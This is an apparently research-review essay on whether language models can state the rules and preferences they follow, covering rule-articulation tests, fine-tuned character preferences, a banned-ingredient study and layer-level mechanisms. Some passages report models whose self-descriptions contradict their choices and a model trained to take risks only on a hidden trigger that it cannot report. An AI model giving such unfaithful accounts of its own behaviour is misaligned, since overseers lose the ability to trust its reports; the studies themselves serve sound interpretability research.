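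The fine-tuned model was not just guessing on the multiple-choice questions, since it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on two types of rule. It chose correctly only 8% of the time when the rule was that a string does not start with a certain word, and 17% of the time when the rule was that a string does not contain a certain word. This may be because the model preferred rules about what a string contains, whatever the labels were. After training on correct choices for other rule types, it scored 73% and 92% on these two, respectively.

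Training helped much less with free answers. Sherburn and colleagues trained the model on 500 correct statements of nine rule types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It scored zero on seven of the ten types. On the other three it scored 5%, 15% and 40%, the last on rules that require two words in alphabetical order. Longer training, more varied wording and worked examples of reasoning did not help much. Sherburn and colleagues point out that ten rule types may have been too few for the model to learn how to state rules in general.

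GPT-3's scores of zero make its answers look worse than they were. It often named the right word but gave the wrong rule. When strings had to end with "sharp", for example, it answered that they contain "sharp" and a noun. Most five-word strings contain a noun, so this is almost the same as "contains 'sharp'", which would label many strings correctly. Dienes and colleagues applied people's reported rules to the test strings, so partial rules like this earned credit. Sherburn and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, so we cannot compare GPT-3's zero with the 55% that people's reported rules scored on letter strings.

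### An outsider could work out the rule

GPT-4's correct answers do not show that it was reporting on itself, because it could have worked out the rule from the labelled strings in its prompt. Sherburn and colleagues tried the problems themselves and found that a person could identify any of the 29 types of rule from 16 examples, whereas GPT-4 had 64. They therefore regard success on the free test as necessary but not sufficient for showing introspection.

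The wording of the test makes this worse. The question "What is the most likely pattern being used to label the inputs above?" is about the experimenters' rule, not the model's, because the experimenters chose those labels. A model could answer it perfectly even if it labelled new strings in some other way. The model can also see the labelled inputs when it answers, whereas people in most artificial grammar experiments had to describe the rules from memory.

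Altered strings make the test easier to mark because they leave only one natural rule that fits all the examples, but they also give an outsider all the evidence needed to find that rule. Examples that fit two rules would be a better test. Suppose every "True" string contains both "lizard" and a digit, and no "False" string contains either. The model's labels for new strings with only one of the two would show which it relies on, and an outsider could not tell this from the original examples. If the rule the model stated matched those labels, that would be better evidence of introspection, though still not proof. The model might be more sensitive to "lizard" than to digits, both when it labels strings and when it looks for a pattern in the examples.

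Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much an outsider can work out from labels. One model labels texts by a written criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels and writes a criterion that would produce those labels. The first model then labels new texts by each criterion, and the researchers measure how closely the two sets of labels agree. They compare labels rather than wording because the second model can pick up words that sound right without having found the rule, much as GPT-3 did with "sharp".

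They tried this with 1,270 criteria and 14 models of different sizes, and compared the results with those for simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For 321 criteria, the second model did about as well as on these simple rules. For another 884, results were still improving up to the most capable of the 14 models. For the remaining 65, results levelled off below the standard set by the simple rules, even with the much stronger GPT-5.6. Many of these 65 depended on who wrote a text or who it was for, as with a comedian's "comic voice".

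The rules in ArticulateRules are simple and checkable, which is the kind outsiders can infer most easily. A better test of introspection would use criteria that outsiders cannot infer from the labels. Spangher and colleagues did not run such a test, because their first model had the criterion in its prompt and could have repeated it.

Sherburn and colleagues suggested looking inside the model instead. If the same internal activity contributed to both the model's labels and its stated rule, the statement would be more likely to come from introspection. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a tool, GoalScope, that tries to turn a model's internal activity into a description of the rule it is applying. On prompts with examples of simple relations, such as countries and their capitals, GoalScope identified some relations correctly more than 80% of the time but averaged 36% across all 39. It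 is not yet reliable enough to check most of a model's statements.

### What makes an object "wudsy"?

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task that Piantadosi and colleagues had given people in 2016. The learner sees groups of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, decides which objects in each group are "wudsy", and finds out the right answers after each group. People saw pictures, and the models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle".

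Of the 112 rules, 34 used only "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the group, such as "the only blue object". On the last quarter of about 75 objects, GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the simpler rules, and people were right 93% of the time. For the rules about the group, GPT-4 scored 74% and people scored 79%.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling each new group. Loo and colleagues turned the stated rules into code and applied them to the objects to see how well the rules predicted GPT-4's labels.

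| Measure | Rules using "and", "or" and "not" | Rules that depend on the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that match the rule it stated | 96% | 96% (from a sample) |
| GPT-4's labels that match the true rule, last quarter | 93% | 69% |
| Final stated rules that are correct | 15 of 34 | 0 of 78 |

GPT-4's labels fitted the rules it stated very well, even when those rules were wrong. For example, when the true rule was "circle or blue, but not both", it stated that wudsy objects are large green circles or medium yellow circles, which is true of only 71% of the objects it had seen. For rules that depend on the group, it tended to list the feature combinations of earlier wudsy objects. Its labels matched these lists much better than they matched the true rules, which a marker would have missed by comparing its statements only with the true rules.

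Loo and colleagues concluded that the labels and the stated rules probably come from a common representation inside the model. But GPT-4 wrote each rule before it labelled the objects, so it could have labelled them by applying the written rule. In that case the stated rule would be a faithful report of how GPT-4 labelled the objects, but GPT-4 might not have used that rule before writing it down.

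The accuracy scores somewhat support this reading. When GPT-4 did not have to state a rule, it labelled 99% of the objects late in each list correctly for the simpler rules, compared with 93% when it did. For rules about the group, the figures were 74% and 69%. GPT-4 may have been using something better than the rules it could write, and switched to the written rules when asked for them. The differences are small, though, and Loo and colleagues ran each list only once in each condition. In ArticulateRules, labels and statements came from separate prompts, so a model could not copy its labels from its stated rule.

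Loo and colleagues counted a final rule as correct if it fitted all the labelled objects, so more than half of GPT-4's final rules for the simpler set contradicted at least one example in the prompt. A computer model of human learning, which builds rules from a stock of logical operations, found a correct rule for 82% of the simpler set. That model started with the right operations, but its success shows that the examples usually contained enough information to find a correct rule. GPT-4's wrong statements were therefore failures to work out the rule from the examples, as an outsider would, and possibly also failures of introspection.

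Piantadosi and colleagues had also asked people to describe their rules. According to Loo and colleagues, they did not analyse the descriptions and reported only that these were generally "much less specific" than the rules people seemed to be using. So there is no human figure to compare with GPT-4's 15 out of 34. People may have known rules they could not put into words, or they may have had little reason to write careful descriptions.

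### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of ArticulateRules on models from 2025 or 2026, although Sherburn and colleagues released it in a form others can run. Current models would probably score much higher, judging by Claude Opus 4.8's result on the linguistics olympiad problems. Because the examples are in the prompt, a higher score would mainly show that the models had become better at finding patterns.

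The closest test of newer models uses picture puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each puzzle shows how a few grids of coloured squares change, and the solver must change a new grid in the same way. The models gave a rule along with each answer. o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, and people solved 73% when they saw them as pictures.

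The models' answers agreed with their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, whether or not the answers were correct. The rules were often not the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. In one puzzle, the solution is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-smallest code number, which happened to give the right answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of people's rules for correct answers. People also never saw the code numbers, so they could not have used Claude's rule.

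An unintended rule can still be an accurate self-report. If Claude really did compare code numbers, its strange rule described what it did. One correct grid can't establish this, because many rules could produce the same grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made similar puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to newer open models, but did not score any stated rules. The most accurate model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. So a model that solves a single grid may not be following any one rule consistently.

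When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of numbers, the gap reversed. With access to programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they may have identified the rule but not read the picture accurately enough to apply it.

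## Can language models state rules that training put into their weights?

When GPT-4 stated the rule for sorting strings of words, the labelled strings were in its prompt, so it could have worked out the rule by reading them, as a person could. A fine-tuned model that is asked for the rule in a new conversation can't see the training examples and has to rely on its weights. Experimenters choose rules at random to keep the model from guessing them by common sense. They also ask for the rule immediately, without letting the model write out any reasoning first, to keep it from inferring the rule from its own answers.

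A correct answer on this test proves more, but the test isn't always harder to pass. In *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. The training data showed outputs for particular inputs, such as 6 for an input of 19, but never gave a definition. When asked for definitions, the model gave most of the simpler ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It did worse when it had the examples in its prompt instead. The prompt had room for only 200 examples, whereas fine-tuning used thousands, but going from 10 examples to 200 had hardly helped. Treutlein and colleagues did not let the model reason step by step about the examples, and doing so might have changed the result.

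### A hundred characters with random preferences

In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and three colleagues tested models on rules made of numbers. This let them measure how close each report came to the actual rule, whereas a definition of a function is either right or wrong. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the test on other models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026).

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth might choose between flats, for example, and Jason Bourne between vacuum systems. Each option had five attributes, such as a flat's size and noise. For each character, a random weight between -100 and +100 determined how much each attribute mattered, with negative weights for things the character disliked. The models saw pairs of options and which one the character chose,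 but never the weights.

Suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of +60 and noise a weight of -40, and the flats differ only in these two attributes. We scale each attribute from 0 (the lowest value a flat can have) to 1 (the highest), multiply it by its weight and add the results.

| Flat | Size, from 0 to 1 | Noise, from 0 to 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | (60 × 0.70) - (40 × 0.75) = 12 |
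| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | (60 × 0.40) - (40 × 0.10) = 20 |

Macbeth chooses flat B, although it is smaller. The model sees both flats and the answer "B". Flat A is larger by 0.30 and noisier by 0.65, so the choice shows only that noise matters at least 46% as much as size (0.30 divided by 0.65). The true figure is 67%. Other pairs of flats narrow the range, and the model has to combine evidence from many choices to get the proportions right.

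After the training, Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate from each model's choices how heavily it weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to rate these weights itself, on a scale from -100 to 100. It had to reply with only five numbers. The model had made no choices in that conversation, so it could not infer its preferences by rereading them.

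The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For untrained models, the correlations were 0.10 and -0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what such characters would like. Other researchers had found that models can describe broad tendencies that they learned in fine-tuning, such as a preference for risk, but here each model had 500 separate weights to report.

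Correlations of about 0.5 still leave a lot of error. Plunkett and colleagues compared weights and did not use the reports to predict choices, but we can estimate how accurate such predictions would have been. If the attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, two sets of weights with a correlation of *r* lead to the same choice about 1 - arccos(*r*)/180° of the time. For a correlation of 0.54, that is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. By this estimate, someone who relied on GPT-4o's account of its preferences would mispredict nearly a third of its choices.

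### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, this time on examples of accurate reports. Each example paired the question about weights with the true weights of one of 50 characters. The researchers tested the models on the other 50 characters, whose answers the models hadn't seen, then repeated the process with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

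They also tested whether the training helped with preferences that nobody had trained into the models. They introduced 100 new characters making new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models had to rely on their own assumptions about what these characters would like, and the researchers estimated the weights behind those assumptions from 100 choices per character.

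| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own assumptions, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' own assumptions, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

By the same rough calculation, reports with a correlation of 0.75 would predict about 77% of choices. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation for people in similar tasks is about 0.8.

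The improvement carried over to the new characters, so the models had learned something more general than facts about the old ones. However, the improvement may have come from something other than better access to their own preferences. For example, a model that hadn't understood that dislikes should get negative numbers would give more accurate reports after seeing a few correct ones. Common sense could also help with the new characters, because a model that assumes people want cheap cereal will both choose it and report that preference. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training improves reports about anything other than the weights of attributes.

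The models may also have been reporting a character's preferences rather than their own, which would not require introspection any more than it does when a novelist lists a character's likes and dislikes. Plunkett and colleagues say they later found similar results when the models made choices for themselves, which makes this less of a worry.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) raises a harder problem. Causal bypassing would occur if training changed a model's behaviour and its report separately, so that the report was accurate but did not depend on the state it described. For instance, learning Macbeth's choices might give the model both a tendency to pick quiet flats and a stored description of Macbeth as someone who likes quiet. If we removed the tendency but left the description, the model would still say that Macbeth likes quiet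 while choosing noisy flats. Its original report would have been faithful but not grounded, and we cannot tell from a correlation whether this happened.

### Five banned ingredients

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found that a model could follow a much simpler rule but almost never state it. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in its recipes.

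Agarwal did this in two ways, without telling the model in either case that anything was banned. In the first, the untrained model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute (olive oil for butter, maple syrup for sugar), and the model trained on the edited recipes. In the second, the model wrote eight recipes at a time for the same dish, and the training rewarded recipes that contained fewer of the five ingredients.

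Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes:

| Question and measure | Untrained | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? (answers with none of the five) | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a professional chef use? (answers with at least one of the five) | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? (average number of the five named) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
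| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which would you not use? (answers naming at least one of the five) | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The trained models also followed the rule when they wrote recipes. The model trained on edited recipes left out all five ingredients 94% of the time, and the one trained by reward did so 96% of the time. But when asked what they would avoid, they named on average fewer than one banned ingredient in every six answers. The model trained by reward reported less than the other, although Agarwal had expected it to report more because it had to discover for itself what earned the reward.

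These results are weaker evidence of a gap between using a rule and stating it than they seem, because a model has to produce the word "garlic" to say that it avoids garlic, and the training had made it less likely to produce that word. When asked about a professional chef, the model trained by reward named any of the five ingredients in only 14% of its answers, although chefs use butter and the question had nothing to do with the model's own ban. Since the model rarely names these ingredients even when describing someone else's cooking, its failure to mention butter is weak evidence that it doesn't know its own rule.

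Agarwal could have avoided this difficulty by asking a question that the model could answer with a letter, such as whether its recipes leave out (A) butter or (B) onions. None of the four questions offered such options.

The comparison with the untrained model is also misleading, because that model had no ban to report. It left out all five ingredients in only 4% of its own lists, so when it named butter as something it would avoid, it was not reporting a rule that it followed. The fall from 0.48 to 0.16 therefore does not mean that the model lost self-knowledge.

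In another experiment, Agarwal rewarded a model for leaving out the ingredients when asked what it would use and for including them when asked what a chef would use. The model never learned to treat the two questions differently. Whenever it got better at one, it got worse at the other, and by the end it left out all five ingredients in only about 3% of its own lists. Yet it named 0.76 of the five as things it would avoid, more than any other model did. The model that best reported the ban did not follow it, so the score seems mainly to measure how readily a model mentions these ingredients.

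The trained models still failed to state a rule that they were following. Agarwal tried to fix this by adding 20 examples to the 900 edited recipes. Each example paired a question about what the model avoids with an answer that named all five ingredients. When the model compared itself with a chef, it still named an average of 0.16 ingredients. When Agarwal told it that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, it named at least one of them in 43% of its answers, up from 19%. The extra examples seem to have helped with only one wording of the question. They also made the model follow the rule less consistently, with only 78% of its own lists now free of all five ingredients.

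### Could the model predict its own recipes?

Agarwal concluded that the model had access to its constraints and failed only when asked to list them. The evidence was the model's answers about which ingredients it would personally use. These correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient.

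These figures don't seem to come from a model that was following the ban. The model left garlic out of only 19% of the recipes behind them, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients in more than 90% of its recipes. Agarwal does not say which version of the model produced the figures, but it may have been the one before fine-tuning. If so, they show that a model can predict its ordinary cooking somewhat better than simple averages do, but not whether it can report a rule it learned through fine-tuning.

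The trained models' own lists are better evidence that they could say what they would do. About 90% of the lists and 94 to 96% of the recipes contained none of the five ingredients. But listing a dish's ingredients is very close to writing a recipe for it, so the same suppressed words would be missing from both. Similarly, a native speaker asked how they would describe a ball who answers "big red ball" has followed the rule for adjective order without stating it.

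### Why did some models succeed?

Model size probably explains part of the difference. Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to choose for 100 characters with random preferences. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended preference weights and the weights their choices reflected. Only the largest began to report its trained preferences with any accuracy, and with better training settings its reports reached a correlation of 0.83. The same was true of Gemma 4: a model with 31 billion parameters could report its preferences well, but a much smaller one could not.

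The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights did worse than guessing. Their reports correlated negatively with their choices, so they tended to describe preferences opposite to the ones they acted on. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain this. Agarwal's model was about the same size, so a larger one might have reported the ban better.

But smaller models can sometimes report what they have learned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights to take risks with money, for example by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. They used a very small adapter on a single layer of the model. Every time they asked, the model then described itself as inclined to take risks.

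Whether a model can state a rule can also depend on which layers the training changes. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a model with 12 billion weights on the function 3x + 2. The model could describe the function after training with an adapter on one early layer, but it almost never could after training with adapters on all its layers. Atkinson and colleagues likewise got much better reports from a 14-billion-weight model by changing only its earlier layers. So failure after one kind of training does not show that a model is too small to report the rule.

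### Rules that fit a familiar idea

A preference for risk may be easy to report because models already have a concept of risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often works by pushing a model's internal activity towards a concept it learned earlier. They found that adding a fixed set of numbers to one layer could make a model both choose gambles more often and describe itself as risk-seeking, for example by answering "risk" when asked what it prefers.

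If this is right, the results from Agarwal and from Bozoukov and colleagues could have similar causes. Training a model to take risks makes it more likely to say "risk", which happens to be the right answer, but training a model to avoid garlic makes it less likely to say "garlic", which would also have been right. So only the first model seems to have self-knowledge, even if neither has special access to how it makes decisions.

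This explanation works less well for Plunkett and colleagues' characters. A general push towards quiet would not help a model report that Macbeth cares about noise two thirds as much as about size, especially if another character loves noise. The model has to keep 100 sets of preferences apart and report the proportions within each. Its reports are therefore more impressive than one-word reports about risk, though less accurate.

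Rules with conditions seem harder to report. Wang and colleagues trained their model to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples. But when they tested whether it could report that its behaviour depended on a trigger, it did worse than the untrained model. Earlier researchers had got better results on this task, so models can sometimes report such rules.

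Models may also find it easier to state a rule that has a name. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on two functions without naming either. Each training example gave three input-output pairs from one of the functions, which was chosen at random. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly. They did better than chance at picking the two functions from a list of options, but they often failed. When each function has a name, the model can associate the rule with that name, and the experimenter can use it to ask about the rule.

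### How the question is asked

People recognise much more of an artificial grammar than they can recall, and the same may be true of models and their trained rules. Plunkett and colleagues gave models the five attributes and asked only for a number for each, whereas Agarwal's models had to come up with the parts of the rule themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues made one of their questions easier still by asking whether the model preferred risk or safety. The models that reported well also tended to be given more of the answer.

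Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights to play a game in which it steers a conversation so that the other person says a secret word, such as "ring", without the model saying it first. Like Agarwal's training, this discouraged the model from producing the word that it would later need for its answer. But some of the questions did not require the word, such as one asking for a dictionary definition of what the model wanted the user to say and another asking for a situation in which the word would come up naturally. With adapters on all layers, 72% of the model's answers pointed to the right word when it was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". These figures include questions that did require the word, so they don't show how much the questions that didn't require it helped.

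Agarwal's recipes would be a good way to test these explanations separately. A researcher could train a small and a large model on the same ban, then ask each to describe the flavours its recipes lack, or to choose the missing ingredients from a lettered list. If the small model could do this but still could not name garlic, the problem would lie in producing the word. If only the large model could do it, size would be the likelier explanation. The researcher would also need to ask the same questions of models not trained on the ban, and of models trained to avoid five other ingredients, because a model that always names garlic as missing will sometimes be right by chance.

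## What inside a model separates using a rule from reporting it?

Questioning a model can show that it fails to state a rule, but researchers have to examine the model itself to find out why. One possible explanation dates from the early 1990s, when psychologists built small neural networks that learned to sort letter strings roughly as people do, although the networks contained no explicit statement of the grammar.

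Dienes (1992), in *Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning*, trained such networks on the 20 strings that people usually study from Reber and Allen's grammar. The simplest networks had 30 units, one for each of the five letters in each of six positions. A unit was on if its letter appeared in its position. The network predicted each unit's state from the other units through connections of varying strength, and after each string a learning rule adjusted those strengths to reduce the prediction errors.

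In this grammar, for example, a string that starts with V always has X second. Suppose the network is given such a string and predicts the X with a strength of 0.4, when the right value is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection from "V first" to "X second" grows by 0.1 × (1 - 0.4) = 0.06. To sort a new string, the trained network predicts each letter from all the others and accepts the string if the predictions fit it well.

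Networks of this type could sort the 50 test strings at least as accurately as people. Strings that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the networks. For grammatical strings, difficulty for the networks correlated with difficulty for people at 0.56 to 0.69, about as high as the average correlation between different groups of people (0.68). Models that stored whole strings and compared new ones with them could not predict which grammatical strings people found hard.

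Dienes could describe what the networks had learned as a set of substitutions. The study strings VXTTVT and VXTVT share their first three letters, then one continues with TVT and the other with VT. A network that has learned both will also accept TVT in place of VT at that point in other strings, so if it has learned the study string MTTVT, it will accept the new string MTTTVT. Such substitutions produce 13 of the 25 grammatical test strings, and 11 of them were among the 13 strings that people sorted best.

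The substitutions are rules, and Dienes could write them down after some algebra, but the network contains only connection strengths. Dienes suggested that people may also follow rules without representing them in symbols, which would explain why they cannot report them. The networks are an incomplete model of people because, unlike people, they cannot apply what they have learned to a new set of letters.

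Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith described what such a network learns as "knowledge in the network rather than knowledge for the network". The network can use it only to sort strings. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* describes simulations that add a second network, which takes the first network's internal states as input. In a language model, by contrast, the same network can both make a choice and write a sentence about it. The question is whether the computation that writes the sentence can use what the network has learned for making the choice.

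### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B only on choices and saved copies of it during training. They found that the model learned to choose for their 100 characters long before it could describe the characters' preferences.

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
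| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By the same rough calculation as for GPT-4o, the reports would predict about 58% of the choices after 1,000 steps and 81% after 3,000. Incomplete learning cannot explain the early failure, because the last column compares the reports with the model's actual choices, including its mistakes.

Before this training, the model's reports matched its choices moderately well. Atkinson and colleagues think the model was using common sense for both, for instance by assuming that people like quiet hotels. Training on random preferences then changed its choices, and the accuracy of its reports fell sharply before recovering.

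The collapse did not appear when they let the model write out its reasoning before answering, although they tried this in only one training run. The model may have used the written reasoning to imagine a few choices and infer the preferences from them.

### Where the preferences are stored

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3 32B. Each layer receives a long list of numbers (the model's activations), computes a result from them, adds it to them and passes the list on. The layers always run in the same order, so a computation at layer 40 cannot use a preference that enters the activations at layer 50, unless the model generates text and then processes that text from the first layer.

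This suggests a simple reason why a model might use a preference but not report it. Suppose much of the model's existing machinery for describing things is in the middle layers. Training could then store a preference too late for this machinery to use it, but early enough to affect the choice between A and B. Sherburn and colleagues' untested guess that fine-tuning only added a final classifier to GPT-3 is an extreme version of this idea.

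To find out which layers the preferences depended on, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from the first layer and then, separately, from the last. If removing the adapter from the first 20 layers makes no difference, the preferences probably depend on later ones. In the copy that reported well, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier than in the copy that reported badly. The preferences seemed to have moved towards the start of the model during training.

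That is a modest shift in a model with 64 layers, and the two copies also differed in how long they had trained. A better test is to limit in advance which layers can learn the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues did this with Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers and had reported its preferences inaccurately when they trained every layer. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still learned to choose well, and its reports were much more accurate.

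Training fewer weights does not by itself explain this result. When they instead fixed the first 20 or more layers and trained only the later ones, the reports were unrelated to the choices. With the first 5, 10 or 15 layers fixed, the reports tended to be the opposite of the choices. Training all 40 layers also gave bad reports, so it seems that being able to train the early layers is not enough, and that training tends to rely on the later layers when they can also change.

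### Facts that a model can recall but not use

A similar problem occurs when models learn facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, then asked questions that required combining two facts. For example, a model might learn that a gene is expressed in embryos and that a drug targets this gene, and then be asked which drug targets genes expressed in embryos.

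On the biomedical facts, the models recalled about 99% of what they had learned but answered only 8 to 18% of the combined questions correctly. Dai and colleagues then reran the same questions, copying the activations for the starting term ("embryo" in this example) from one layer into another. With the best choice of layers, the models answered 32 to 54% correctly. In the three Qwen models on which they tried it, copying activations from an unrelated fact helped much less.

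The copying gave the models no new information, so some of the failures must have happened because the information was in the wrong place. The figures are an upper limit because Dai and colleagues chose the layers that worked best. In a separate experiment, they trained models so that the starting term's activations in a middle layer resembled those in a later layer. This nearly doubled the accuracy of two Qwen models on combined questions without any copying.

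The copies that helped came from both early and late layers, and nearly all of them went into the middle ones. Some of the information was therefore present before the middle layers, but apparently not in a form they could use. These results complicate the idea that information is useful only if the model stores it early.

### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

A grounded report comes from the same internal state as the choice, so Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of an adapter mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting.

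Activation patching directly tests whether a part of a model matters. In the example from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If Mary gives the bag instead, the model answers "John". A researcher can copy the activations of one part of the model from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to "Mary", that part carries information that determines the answer.

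Every part needs a separate run, which takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the results of all these runs at once. It uses calculus to find how much the answer would change if each activation changed slightly, then assumes that larger changes have proportional effects. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "Mary" by 0.03, raising it by 0.5 should raise the score by about 1.5.

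The estimate can be wrong because effects in a neural network are often not proportional to the size of the change. Nanda recommends the method for finding parts worth testing, not for confirming that they matter. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways the method misses important parts. Atkinson and colleagues reduced the error by switching the adapter on in seven steps and re-estimating at each step.

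The researchers began with the two saved copies of Qwen3 32B, an earlier one that reported badly and a later one that reported well. They trained a small new adapter on top of each copy to choose for one new character, using the same data for both. They repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later copy reported accurately.

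For each model, they scored how much every part of the new adapter mattered for choosing and for reporting, then measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting are 2, 1 and 0, the similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. If they are 0, 0 and 3, the similarity is 0.

| Average for 32 models of each kind | Accurate reports | Inaccurate reports |
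|---|---|---|
| Layer that matters most for choosing | 38 | 49 |
| Layer that matters most for reporting | 38 | 38 |
| Similarity between choosing and reporting | 0.34 | 0.08 |

In the models with inaccurate reports, the layer where the adapter most affected choices came 11 layers after the layer where it most affected reports. We would expect this if the preferences arrived too late to be used in the report.

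Because these scores are estimates, Atkinson and colleagues checked them by changing the models. They found the parts of each adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported their rules accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is better evidence of grounding than a correlation between reports and choices. Morris and Plunkett had worried that training might give a model a tendency and a separate description of it. If the two depend on the same parts, removing the tendency should damage the description too. But with a similarity of 0.34, some parts may still serve only one of the tasks.

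### What the comparison leaves open

All 32 models with accurate reports shared one underlying copy of Qwen3, and all 32 with inaccurate reports shared another. The study therefore tested many characters but only two underlying models, so the difference in similarity could come from some other effect of longer training.

Atkinson and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids this problem. The early copy reported some characters' preferences better than others, so they checked whether choosing and reporting were more similar for those characters. They were, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity would be a poor guide to which of this model's reports to believe.

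Similarity also doesn't reliably predict whether a particular model reports accurately, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues point out that some models with accurate reports but low similarity may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer for a reason unrelated to how they choose.

The preferences in these experiments were also unusually simple weighted sums. It is unclear whether the same pattern would appear for a rule with exceptions or a value such as honesty.

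Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen3 family. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model also stored its preferences earlier when it reported them well, but it did not learn to choose long before it learned to report. In each training run, either its choices and reports improved together or its reports stayed bad.

### One direction for a behaviour and its description

Some behaviours need a much simpler mechanism than 100 sets of preferences do. A layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers call a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in that list a direction. The smallest adapter that Bozoukov and colleagues used could only push one layer's activations along a single direction, by an amount that could depend on the text. They also tried replacing the adapter with a push that was the same every time.

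They fine-tuned models to take risks, to write insecure code or to get someone to say "ring" or "spring", then asked the models about these behaviours. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest adapter, best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
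| Constant push taken from that adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Constant push trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single direction therefore worked almost as well as a full set of adapters. These figures cover only what the models said about themselves, but the fixed vector that Wang and colleagues added for risk also changed the models' choices.

Wang and colleagues also examined what their adapters added to the activations. An adapter trained on choices about risk pushed the activations along nearly the same line even when the model read a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with this push included "cautious" and "lowering". The adapter seems to have strengthened a general idea of caution.

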